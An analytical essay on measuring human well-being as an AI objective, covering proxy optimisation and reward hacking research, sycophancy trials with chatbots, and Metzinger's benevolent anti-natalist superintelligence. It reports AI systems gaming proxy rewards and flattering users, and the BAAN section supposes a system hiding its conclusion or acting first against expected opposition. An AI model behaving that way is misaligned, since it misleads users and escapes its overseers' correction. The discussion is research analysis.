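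Bostrom argues that a system might know what its programmers meant without having that as its goal. He is answering the common objection that an intelligent system would know what they meant. A system built to make people happy would take the programmers' intentions into account only when doing so helped it make people happy. Today's language models can easily explain what is wrong with the paralysed smile, so ignorance is a less likely cause of failure than it seemed in 2014. But that ability doesn't settle what a system will do after training has rewarded it for raising a score.

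Another reply is to set a threshold instead of a maximum, for example by telling the system to keep everyone's life satisfaction at 8 or above. Bostrom objects that a system can never be certain it has reached its target, so it may go on using resources to make sure. A simpler objection in the case of well-being is that a threshold doesn't restrict how the system reaches it, and lowering people's standards may still be the easiest way to get to 8.

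The IEET essay is less sure than Bostrom about how seriously to take these scenarios. It notes that some critics think they assume a particular design of AI that nobody has to build, and it doubts that anyone knows how far-fetched a possibility has to be before we can ignore it. The examples are most useful for testing a proposed target, because they show which outcomes would score well on it. They don't show how likely a real system is to produce those outcomes.

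### Would a richer measure be enough?

If an AI can too easily maximise a single number in perverse ways, an obvious answer is to measure more things. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, agree that this helps up to a point. They consider PERMA, a psychological model that divides well-being into positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. People with paralysed faces, implanted electrodes or forced lobotomies (another of their examples) would be unlikely to score well on all five.

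They then describe a case that a richer measure does not rule out. An AI whose goal is to make all people flourish carries out a secret genocide until the few survivors, who know nothing about it, all flourish. These survivors could have excellent relationships, meaningful work and every other component of PERMA.

Aliman and Kester blame what they call the *perspectival fallacy*, in which designers score future states of the world as if they were remote observers. This leaves out how the people setting the goal respond to the scenario, including how it comes about. The genocide would horrify nearly everyone alive, but the score doesn't include their horror because it covers only the people who remain.

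This case arises partly because "all people flourish" describes a proportion, which a system can raise by removing people from the count. A system that maximised total well-being would count every good life it ended as a loss. Even so, deception, coercion and broken promises can all lead to outcomes that look fine on any list of well-being indicators, however long.

Their remedy, *augmented utilitarianism*, has two main parts. First, the AI's utility function should score the whole transition (the starting point, the action and the result), not just the result. Second, the scores should come from people's responses to simulated futures. Because people are bad at predicting their feelings, Aliman and Kester suggest letting them experience possible futures in virtual reality. Society would then keep revising the function as science and opinion changed. Aliman and Kester present this as a method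 for finding out what a society should want an AI to do, not as a theory of what is right.

Scoring the transition is the more convincing part, because a system that gives weight to *how* people become satisfied has some reason not to drug or deceive them. The simulations are more doubtful because, as Aliman and Kester admit, nobody could collect responses to every possible future, so the function would only be an approximation. A powerful optimizer would look for its best options among the futures nobody had simulated.

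A person's response to a simulation is also a proxy. An hour in a headset cannot reproduce ten years of unemployment, and it is likely to overemphasise the change from one life to another, an emphasis that already distorts people's predictions. If the AI helps to build the simulations, it can make a bad future feel pleasant for an hour. Counting people's present reactions also means counting their prejudices, so a society that disliked seeing a minority flourish would give that future a low score. Aliman and Kester hope that immersive technology will increase empathy and reduce bias, but nothing in the method ensures that it will.

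### When the damage is large and when it is mild

Bostrom's examples assume an extremely powerful system, while the assistant choosing an outing loses a few points at most. Recent theory helps to explain the cases in between.

Majka and El-Mhamdi ask what happens to a goal as a system insists on ever higher scores on a proxy for it. In the mildest case they analyse, the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are also independent, the share of each extra point of score that is real improvement is

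Var(W) / [Var(W) + Var(E)]

With standard deviations of 2 for well-being and 1 for the error, the share is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because well-being keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and well-being shrinks towards zero among the very top scorers.

The result is much worse if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning occasionally enormous. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge benefit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, so raising the score moves the goal towards its minimum. In one version, doubling the required score reduces the expected value of the goal to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes a weak regime, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

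This distinction fits well-being measures quite well. Passing moods, vague wording and rounding produce modest errors in both directions, and an assistant that could exploit only these would do limited damage. The errors a system can create by controlling the prompts, giving people drugs or editing their memories are rare among ordinary actions but very large. In the table at the start of this section, the average turns negative because of one such action in a thousand, not because of everyday noise.

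Capping the scale limits how large an error can be, and a scale from 0 to 10 is already capped. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that a cap can cause unintended behaviour when the quantity that matters is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a stock-trading system. The same would be true of pain if the worst pains are a hundred times as bad as mild ones. In that case, a cap would stop a system from reporting impossibly large benefits, but it would also understate the benefit of relieving the worst pains, which would be the most valuable thing the system could do.

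The effect of an error in a measure depends on which options it applies to, as well as on its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of how training changes a language model's behaviour, and proved that wrong scores have little effect when they apply to outputs the model was initially very unlikely to produce. Some errors even help, such as scoring mediocre outputs too low, which makes training less likely to stall on them before it reaches good ones.

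So the same measure can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. A questionnaire on which sedated people score perfectly is harmless in a system that recommends walking routes, but very harmful in one that manages prescriptions in a care home.

Experiments confirm that the damage can be severe even when an AI is well short of superhuman ability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 held-out examples. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and included more citations, and a score for sounding lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so someone judging by style would have thought the training had succeeded.

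Such a collapse is common but not universal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a study in which researchers built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them backfired in five. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods that choose among generated answers, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction once as optimisation increases. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Even then, once there were about 50 candidates, a more cautious selection method beat simply picking the top scorer by 10%.

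How far a system can safely go depends partly on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the real improvement available from a proxy built from pairwise comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ measures how widely the true quality of responses varies, K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, more optimisation brings no further guaranteed gain and may make things worse.

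Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern over that range by training smaller models on the choices of a large model, which stood in for human judgement. In their main experiment, the predicted curve fitted the best achievable gains closely (R² = 0.992), though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The true standard in this experiment, as in some of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, was another model's score. Nobody has measured a curve of this kind with human well-being as the goal.

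*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case of a highly capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require designers to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Designers can patch a failure once they notice it, as Bostrom's programmers did with the smile, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. But the paper also proves that even a proxy that carries little information can improve on doing nothing if the designers limit the system's capabilities by the right amount, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

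The pessimistic theorem makes the strong assumption that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes within a group share a value, and argue that the difficulty would probably remain. Human well-being may be more predictable than that. For example, someone who knows that people hate being deceived about their savings can guess that they would also hate being deceived about their health. The theorem therefore supports the claim that patching failures one at a time won't work more strongly than the claim that every well-being target ends in disaster.

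If limited optimisation is safe and unlimited optimisation is not, developers need to know where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method finds that point, but it requires a sample of true scores to calibrate against. No such sample exists for well-being. The nearest substitute is a second measure that the system can neither access nor influence, such as interviews by people who don't work for the developer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that subtracts points from answers that look unfamiliar. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew, whereas the standard method's accuracy rose and then fell. A well-being assistant could apply the same penalty to any plan unlike those for which researchers had checked the measure. That would rule out electrodes, but also some unusual plans that would have helped.

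Timing makes mistakes harder to notice. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that well-being changes slowly while AI systems go through optimisation cycles quickly. A system that updates every day on recent ratings will mostly learn what moves ratings within a day, such as the mood of the moment or the wording of a question. By the time a yearly survey shows that people's lives have got worse, the system may have made hundreds of updates in the wrong direction.

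## What trials of AI assistants show about immediate and later well-being

Today's assistants learn from immediate choices between two replies, made by raters or sometimes by users. This signal arrives even sooner than a daily rating. Anderson and colleagues think it works well for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge success immediately. They worry more about relationships and hard decisions, where the reply someone wants to hear is often not the one that will help them.

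### What approval measures

Developers have to turn these choices into scores before they can train on them. A common method assumes that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores does not change that figure, so the scale has no neutral point. A developer can use the scale to rank two replies, but not to find out whether either left the person better off than no reply would have.

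Approval mostly resembles decision utility, because developers infer it from a choice. It also includes some instant utility, since a kind reply is pleasant to read, and some predicted utility if the rater thinks about how the advice would turn out. Approval can't measure total utility because most of the feelings the advice will cause haven't happened yet, so nobody can remember how the advice worked out or consider its results when judging their life.

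An easy remedy is to ask raters about long-term benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with highly upvoted Reddit comments on 50 posts about self-discipline. The raters ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they were asked about likely long-term benefit.

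The wording of the question can also change which advice ranks first. In a second study, where a language model revised both kinds of advice, revised human comments ranked first for overall effectiveness and revised GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. A developer who changed only the question could therefore train a different system. But both rankings are predictions about strangers, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined.

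### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise users when the facts don't justify it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

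They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After eight turns, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% higher for being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint of the same name that these participants rated the model's replies 9% higher in quality.

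A system trained on those ratings would learn to flatter. These outcomes are judgements and intentions, not measures of well-being, so they don't show whether flattery made people worse off. If users had rated their mood straight after the conversation, the flattering model might well have scored higher. No measure of the user's own well-being would directly count the harm to a friend who never receives an apology.

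Training a model to be warm may also make it flatter users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers ask a model the same questions before and after warmth training, with and without a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. Any extra errors when the user states the wrong belief must come from the model changing its answer to agree. A friendly tone alone may matter less. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply separately from its content, tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were.

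In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. How one judges flattery depends on which outcome one uses.

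| Outcome | Flattering version compared with neutral version |
|---|---|
| Feeling after each conversation | Better |
| Emotional well-being | No detectable difference |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |

The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because flattery can do the most harm there. Its effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

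Satisfaction probably fell because people changed what they compared their relationships with. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. People saw their friends just as much but seem to have held them to a higher standard. Emotional well-being did not change, so someone who thinks only feelings matter could dismiss the result, but anyone who gives weight to people's own judgements of their lives has reason to count it as a harm.

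### Weeks after the advice

The best evidence on whether AI advice helps people later comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight of them, people discussed their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give specific advice, and whether it had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest.

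Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice conditions said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People with serious problems were not much more cautious, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score. The questionnaires covered topics including mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and work. Straight after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The hobby conversations had temporarily raised people's well-being, but by follow-up both groups were roughly back where they had started.

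Rewarding an assistant for people's well-being straight after a conversation would teach it to change the subject from their problems to their hobbies, while rewarding it for their well-being three weeks later would not favor either topic.

A single combined score can hide effects that cancel out. Someone who leaves a secure job on an assistant's advice may become both more satisfied with life and more anxious. Separate results for life satisfaction and anxiety would show both changes, and a designer who cared mainly about one of them might judge the advice differently. Every group in the trial had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether getting advice is better than getting none.

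At follow-up, participants answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, which received suggestions about hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. Without that comparison group, a developer could easily have concluded that it did. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or people who say they followed advice may feel they ought to report a benefit.

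*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, but from a weaker comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use Flourish, an app that combines a chatbot with short well-being exercises, or to join a waiting list. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and holds shares in it. The others, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest.

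The students rated nine pleasant and nine unpleasant feelings from 0 to 4, so the total for each kind could range from 0 to 36. Subtracting the unpleasant total from the pleasant total gives hedonic balance, though the researchers did not use it as an outcome.

| Group | Time | Pleasant feelings | Unpleasant feelings | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Start | 18.93 | 12.84 | 6.09 |
| App | Week 6 | 19.38 | 12.29 | 7.09 |
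| Waiting | Start | 18.48 | 13.35 | 5.13 |
| Waiting | Week 6 | 17.21 | 12.85 | 4.36 |

The balance rose by 1.00 in the app group and fell by 0.77 in the waiting group, a difference of 1.77, or about a fifth of a step on each of the nine pairs of ratings. Unpleasant feelings fell by about half a point in both groups, so nearly all of the difference comes from pleasant feelings. About three quarters of the difference in pleasant feelings is due to a decline in the waiting group.

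Whether the app helped depends on the measure. It improved pleasant feelings and hedonic balance, but made no detectable difference to unpleasant feelings or to scores on the separate depression, anxiety and stress questionnaires. A system designed mainly to relieve suffering would therefore have little reason to recommend it. The U-index might show a benefit or no difference, because it depends on which feeling was strongest in each part of the day, which the group averages don't show.

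The students who waited received nothing new, so some of the benefit may come from being given an app and knowing what the researchers hoped to find. In the British trial, even a chat about hobbies produced a temporary benefit, which makes this a serious possibility. Only 43% of the app group used the app at least two days a week throughout, as the researchers had asked, and more than a quarter of all students missed the last survey.

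In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examined what changes when an assistant knows more about its user. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long survey, and the third had no personal information. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful over the five days, and personalisation did not speed this up.

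By the end of the trial, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend. They had become less comfortable asking other people if their chatbot remembered earlier conversations or knew nothing about them, but not if it used their survey profile. The three versions would score equally well on usefulness, but the survey version would score best on people's willingness to turn to each other.

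Akbulut and colleagues report results for closeness, reliance, regret and confidence in one's own abilities, but not for mood or life satisfaction, so their study does not show whether personalisation improves well-being. In the British trial, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored slightly higher at follow-up (by 0.05) than people whose chatbot did not, but they did no better than the hobby group.

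The DeepMind study also gives a reason not to rely entirely on what people say about their own conversations. Participants whose chatbot remembered them did not describe their conversations as any more intimate than other participants did, but the number of pieces of personal information researchers counted in their transcripts grew faster.

Most of the evidence on later outcomes concerns an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The British trial, the three-week flattery trial and the student app all used versions of it. Newer assistants may flatter less or give better advice, but researchers still have to choose which outcome to measure.

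### Judging a conversation by what follows

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode in which an assistant would be judged by outcomes that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret, greater clarity and progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and users could always overrule it.

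Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so raters would tend to prefer that reply each time. Over several weeks, such replies could stop the person from facing the fact that the other person isn't interested. Comparing single replies wouldn't reveal this harm, but asking the person about regret two months later might.

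It is hard to work out which reply caused a change in well-being, a difficulty machine learning researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. In the flattery trial, satisfaction with social interactions differed between the flattering and neutral groups by 0.20 standard deviations after 12 conversations. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If each conversation contributed a twelfth of the effect, detecting the effect of one conversation would take 12² = 144 times as many people, or about 56,000 per group. The conversations had at least seven turns each, so detecting the effect of one reply out of 84 would take about 2.8 million people per group.

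A company with hundreds of millions of users could in principle find that many people. But they would have to agree to answer questions weeks later, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to use less data. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The most demanding is to collect later outcomes for whole conversations and train the assistant toward conversations that were followed by good outcomes.

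An intermediate option is to use a second model that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts its eventual outcome. The reward for each reply is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted outcome is 5.0 at the start and becomes 5.4, 5.1 and 6.0 after three replies. The rewards are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.9, which add up to the total change of +1.0. Because the intermediate predictions cancel out, this method spreads credit across the replies without changing which final outcome the system aims for. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

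Regret is a risky measure because people report it in retrospect. The evidence on memory suggests that answers to a follow-up question about a whole month would mostly reflect how the person felt on average. Regret about one decision is harder to check because it depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and even a complete record of the person's feelings would cover only what happened.

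Flattery could also *reduce* regret. Suppose someone sends an angry message on an assistant's advice and loses a friend. If the assistant keeps telling them that they were right, they may regret the message less than they would if it were honest. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single flattering conversation made people more certain that they were in the right. A system trained to minimise regret might therefore learn to flatter, which the well-being mode is supposed to prevent. Comparing randomly assigned groups would not reveal the problem, because the flattered group would report less regret.

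Clarity has a similar weakness. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering assistant rated it higher for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next. This advantage may not last, since people assigned to flattering and neutral assistants in the three-week trial did not differ significantly in how certain they felt. The higher ratings are still a reason to measure clarity well after the conversation and to check whether it was justified.

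Progress towards a goal is easier to verify, for example by checking whether someone applied for a job or whether their bank balance grew. The assistant could still improve its score by steering people towards easier goals, so developers would have to record each goal before the assistant could influence it. They would also need to measure how people feel, because a person can make good progress towards a goal that makes them miserable.

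Another worry is that few people would switch the mode on. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. They chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many of the 148 undergraduates surveyed by Kumar and colleagues also preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like or ordinary chatbot rather than a coach.

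These results don't show that the mode would fail. The 500 participants had only three turns with each style, and nobody told them how it might affect them over time. People often choose a demanding teacher or trainer when they know what they are getting. Low uptake would still make the mode harder to evaluate, because people who choose to be challenged are probably already more motivated than others. A fair test would recruit people willing to use the mode and give it to a random half of them.

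Anderson and colleagues also consider the objection that any such mode imposes someone's idea of a good life. They answer that users would choose the mode, see its purpose and be able to leave it, but they accept that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also argue against keeping the current training and simply adding a coach setting, because the setting would constantly work against a model trained to please.

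### What developers report measuring

According to Anderson and colleagues, companies rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what someone did or helped with the problem that prompted it. Much of what developers do report is about the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. An Anthropic analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found flattery most often in relationship advice. Counts of flattery don't measure how users are doing a month later.

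In its five-day study, Google DeepMind went further and asked people about regret, reliance and their comfort with seeking advice from others. But this was a research trial with paid volunteers, and it does not show that the company uses these outcomes to train its assistants.

The company behind Flourish monitors how users rate their conversations and uses an AI system to estimate risks to their mental health. It also uses feedback on conversations to adapt the chatbot's style to each user, although it does not train the underlying language models on user data. The app therefore adapts partly to users' approval, even though researchers tested it by its effect on mood.

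## If an AI concluded that life is worse than neutral

The failures described so far occur when a measure differs from the well-being it stands for. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a kind and extremely capable AI that measures well-being accurately, finds that most lives contain more bad than good, and decides that future beings on Earth would be better off never existing. *Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters usually conclude that people should not have children.

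The argument has five steps, which rest on different kinds of claim.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence knows our minds and values better than we do, and respects those values | Stipulation |
| It finds that living things almost never reach even a neutral balance over their lives | Facts about feelings, and how one measures them |
| It infers that reducing suffering matters more than increasing joy | Ethics |
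| It explains our disagreement as a bias in favour of existing | Psychology, and whether only feelings count |
| It concludes that non-existence is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings, since nobody can suffer from not existing | Ethics |

The system starts out aiming to maximise happiness, but drops that aim because it finds that suffering and joy are not symmetrical. Suffering comes with an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, which have no equivalent in happiness. Metzinger thinks we dimly recognise this when we judge it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.

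He does not predict that any of this will happen or estimate how likely it is. He claims only that one can describe such a system without contradiction, and that doing so raises questions about our own values. He accepts that the factual premise might be false, or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He calls this happier outcome Scenario 2. He also notes that anti-natalists generally do not want to kill anyone.

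The original story stops when the system "decides to act benevolently", without describing what it does. Metzinger later imagines it gently trying to persuade people, and predicts that humanity would declare war on it. In a German newspaper version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), he adds that the system would foresee this risk. That makes a peaceful ending harder to assume, because a system that expects an attack has a reason to hide its conclusion or act first.

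### A playlist for eternity

Metzinger had already tried to find out how many moments of life people consider worth having. In *Suffering* (2016), he describes an afterlife that lasts forever but contains nothing new. Before dying, you choose moments from your life, which then replay in random order.

Metzinger and his colleagues in Mainz put the question to a group of advanced philosophy students. For a week, a server sent each student ten text messages a day at random times. After each message, the student decided whether they would take the moment just before it into the afterlife. Students accepted between 0 and 36 moments, with an average of 11.8, which he gives as almost 31%.

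Ten messages a day for seven days makes 70, and 11.8 is only 17% of 70. The two figures fit together if the average student answered about 38 prompts:

11.8 / 0.31 ≈ 38

Metzinger reports neither the response rate nor the number of students, so the reason for the shortfall is uncertain. The most likely explanation is that students missed nearly half of the prompts. A response rate of 54% would be low for a sampling study, but not unusually so. The 31% could also be the average of the students' individual percentages. For example, if one student accepted 12 of 60 moments and another accepted 12 of 24, their percentages would average 35%. Dividing 12 by 0.35 would then give about 34 answers per student, although the two averaged 42.

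The missing answers could change the result a lot. Assuming students answered 38 prompts, the share would be 63% if they would have accepted all the moments they missed and 17% if they would have rejected them all.

In a second study, Metzinger removed the afterlife from the question and asked, "Would you like to relive the very last conscious moment in this life?" Students accepted just over 28% of moments. He suggests that mentioning an afterlife had led students to accept slightly more moments in the first study. But if each study had 20 students giving 38 answers each, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Metzinger also says that the data are not significant and that philosophy students are not a representative sample.

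### Why "not worth reliving" is not "worse than neutral"

A moment has to be much better than neutral to be worth adding to the playlist. Suppose a student has already chosen two moments at +8. Adding one at +3 would lower the average level of the afterlife from 8 to about 6.3 without making eternity any longer. A student who wanted the best possible eternity would therefore choose only their single best moment, however pleasant the others were. Metzinger asks whether the rules would allow this.

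The second version avoids that problem but has others. Someone can be glad to have watched a film or heard good news without wanting to do it again, because part of the pleasure was not knowing what came next. A moment that someone wouldn't want to repeat could have been agonizing, boring or fairly pleasant.

Asking people whether they would skip an experience comes closer to finding the neutral point. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) describes a then-unpublished study, drawing on William MacAskill's account in *What We Owe the Future*. Three psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random moments and asked whether they would jump to the end of what they were doing if they could. The task would still get done, so someone making tea would immediately find themselves drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours.

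critter.blog infers that people consider those hours worse than nothing. *Are there lives not worth living?*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, goes further and treats a life whose average falls below the skipping point as probably not worth living. The inference would hold if people skipped an activity only when it subtracted from the total. But someone waiting for a friend may skip a mildly pleasant hour simply to reach a better one sooner.

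Ordinary mood ratings give a much more positive picture than either of Metzinger's questions.

| What people reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Would take the moment into the afterlife | 31% of moments |
| Would relive the moment in this life | 28% of moments |
| Would not skip the current activity | 60% of waking hours |
| Felt at least one positive emotion (mostly French app users) | 74% of moments |
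| Felt only negative emotions (same app users) | 16% of moments |
| Strongest feeling was unpleasant (Texas survey) | 17.7% of the day |

The students rejected 69% of their moments. If their feelings resembled those of the app users, at most 26% of their moments lacked positive emotion, so in at least 43% of all their moments they felt something positive but still rejected the moment.

Even if every rejected moment were below neutral, the balance could still be positive. With 31% of moments at +5 and 69% at −1, the average is 1.55 − 0.69 = +0.86. The balance turns negative only if the rejected moments are, on average, at least 45% as intense as the accepted ones. Milder moments subtract less, and Metzinger describes most human suffering as mild, such as slight boredom or a vague worry about the future. In a press article by Halser, he interprets the pilot as showing "no dramatic suffering".

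Many students tried to explain their low scores. Some said that a doctoral dissertation adds more value to a life than pleasant moments do. Others said that most moments are neutral, that only the best experiences and our memory of them matter, or that one should judge longer periods instead of single moments. Metzinger calls these replies confabulations. He speculates that people evolved a habit of thinking about longer stretches of time whenever the present is dull or unpleasant, which keeps them motivated.

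The students' replies correspond to serious positions about what to measure. The first is based on achievement, the third on remembered utility and the last on something like life satisfaction. The students may have been rationalising, since they offered these views only after a disappointing result. But philosophers such as Velleman defended similar ideas without being prompted by such a result. Calling the replies self-deception also assumes that momentary feelings are the right standard, which the students disputed.

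### Does the evidence support a negative balance?

Surveys about people's lives as a whole mostly suggest that life is better than neutral. In survey results from MacAskill's book, summarised on the blog Astral Codex Ten, 40% of Americans said their lives contain more happiness than suffering, 44% said the two are about even, and 16% said there is more suffering. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. Results from a similar survey in India were close to these. The skipping study estimated that about 12% of people would skip their entire lives.

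Estimates based on life satisfaction depend heavily on where the neutral point is set. *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo, 2022) models answers to the Cantril ladder in 142 countries and sets neutral at 0.949 out of 10, a compromise between an estimate of 0.6 from Ghana and Kenya and one of 1 to 2 from Britain. On that assumption, 6.37% of people have lives below neutral, not far from MacAskill's tentative figure of 10%. But the median in Grilo's model is only 5.22, so setting neutral at 5 would place nearly half of humanity below it.

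According to the London School of Economics, the share of people worldwide who reported stress, worry, sadness and anger during much of the previous day rose from 4.6% in 2009 to 8.3% in 2021. This rise is worrying, but the world is still very far from one in which hardly anyone reaches neutral.

These figures could still be too optimistic. A contributor to *What is a neutral life like?*, another forum discussion, points out that researchers rarely sample people in their last months or those too ill to respond. If the worst pains are as intense as some researchers believe, a few terrible weeks could outweigh years of mild pleasure. Some lives that surveys count as positive would then be negative, though this would not show that nearly all lives are.

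Metzinger can reply that all this evidence consists of people's own reports, and that his superintelligence knows about suffering that people would never discover for themselves. This reply is stronger against overall judgements of a life than against reports of how people feel right now, but he proposes one error that could affect even those reports. People may call a moment "neutral" when they mean "the usual", because they have stopped trying to change a slight but constant frustration. This could matter a great deal, since moving the neutral point by one step was enough to make the earlier example of a day with a headache negative. He supports the idea with careful introspection, but people who introspect carefully might notice faint discomfort that would not otherwise have bothered them.

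The premise also covers every sentient creature on Earth, and Metzinger believes that wild animals suffer far more in total than humans do. Surveys of people cannot test that belief. But even if animal suffering made the planet's total well-being negative, that would not show that human lives are bad for the people who live them. Supporting the claim that non-existence is in *our* interest would require evidence about human lives.

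Some of the disagreement is about values rather than facts. The philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that happiness and suffering are probably not measurable enough to settle whether a life has a positive balance, and that people who disagree about this are mostly making different value judgements. The clearest example is the third step of Metzinger's argument, which gives priority to avoiding suffering. If suffering has some finite extra weight, enough joy can still make up for it. If avoiding suffering has absolute priority, joy doesn't count, and the day with the headache is worth −8 however pleasant the other fifteen hours were. Almost every life would then be negative, and the superintelligence could conclude this with little of its psychological research. Metzinger leaves open which kind of priority it would choose.

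Experiments suggest that most people give suffering extra but finite weight. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine studies with 5,776 participants, which found that people think a population needs more happy members than unhappy ones to be good overall. Enough happiness can therefore outweigh suffering, even though suffering counts for more. On his website Socrethics, Bruno Contestabile, whose work Metzinger cites, defends a stronger asymmetry, partly with psychological evidence that bad experiences affect people more than good ones. But if a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, accurate ratings of those feelings already reflect the difference, so giving the pain extra weight for the same reason would count it twice.

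### Is the wish to live a bias?

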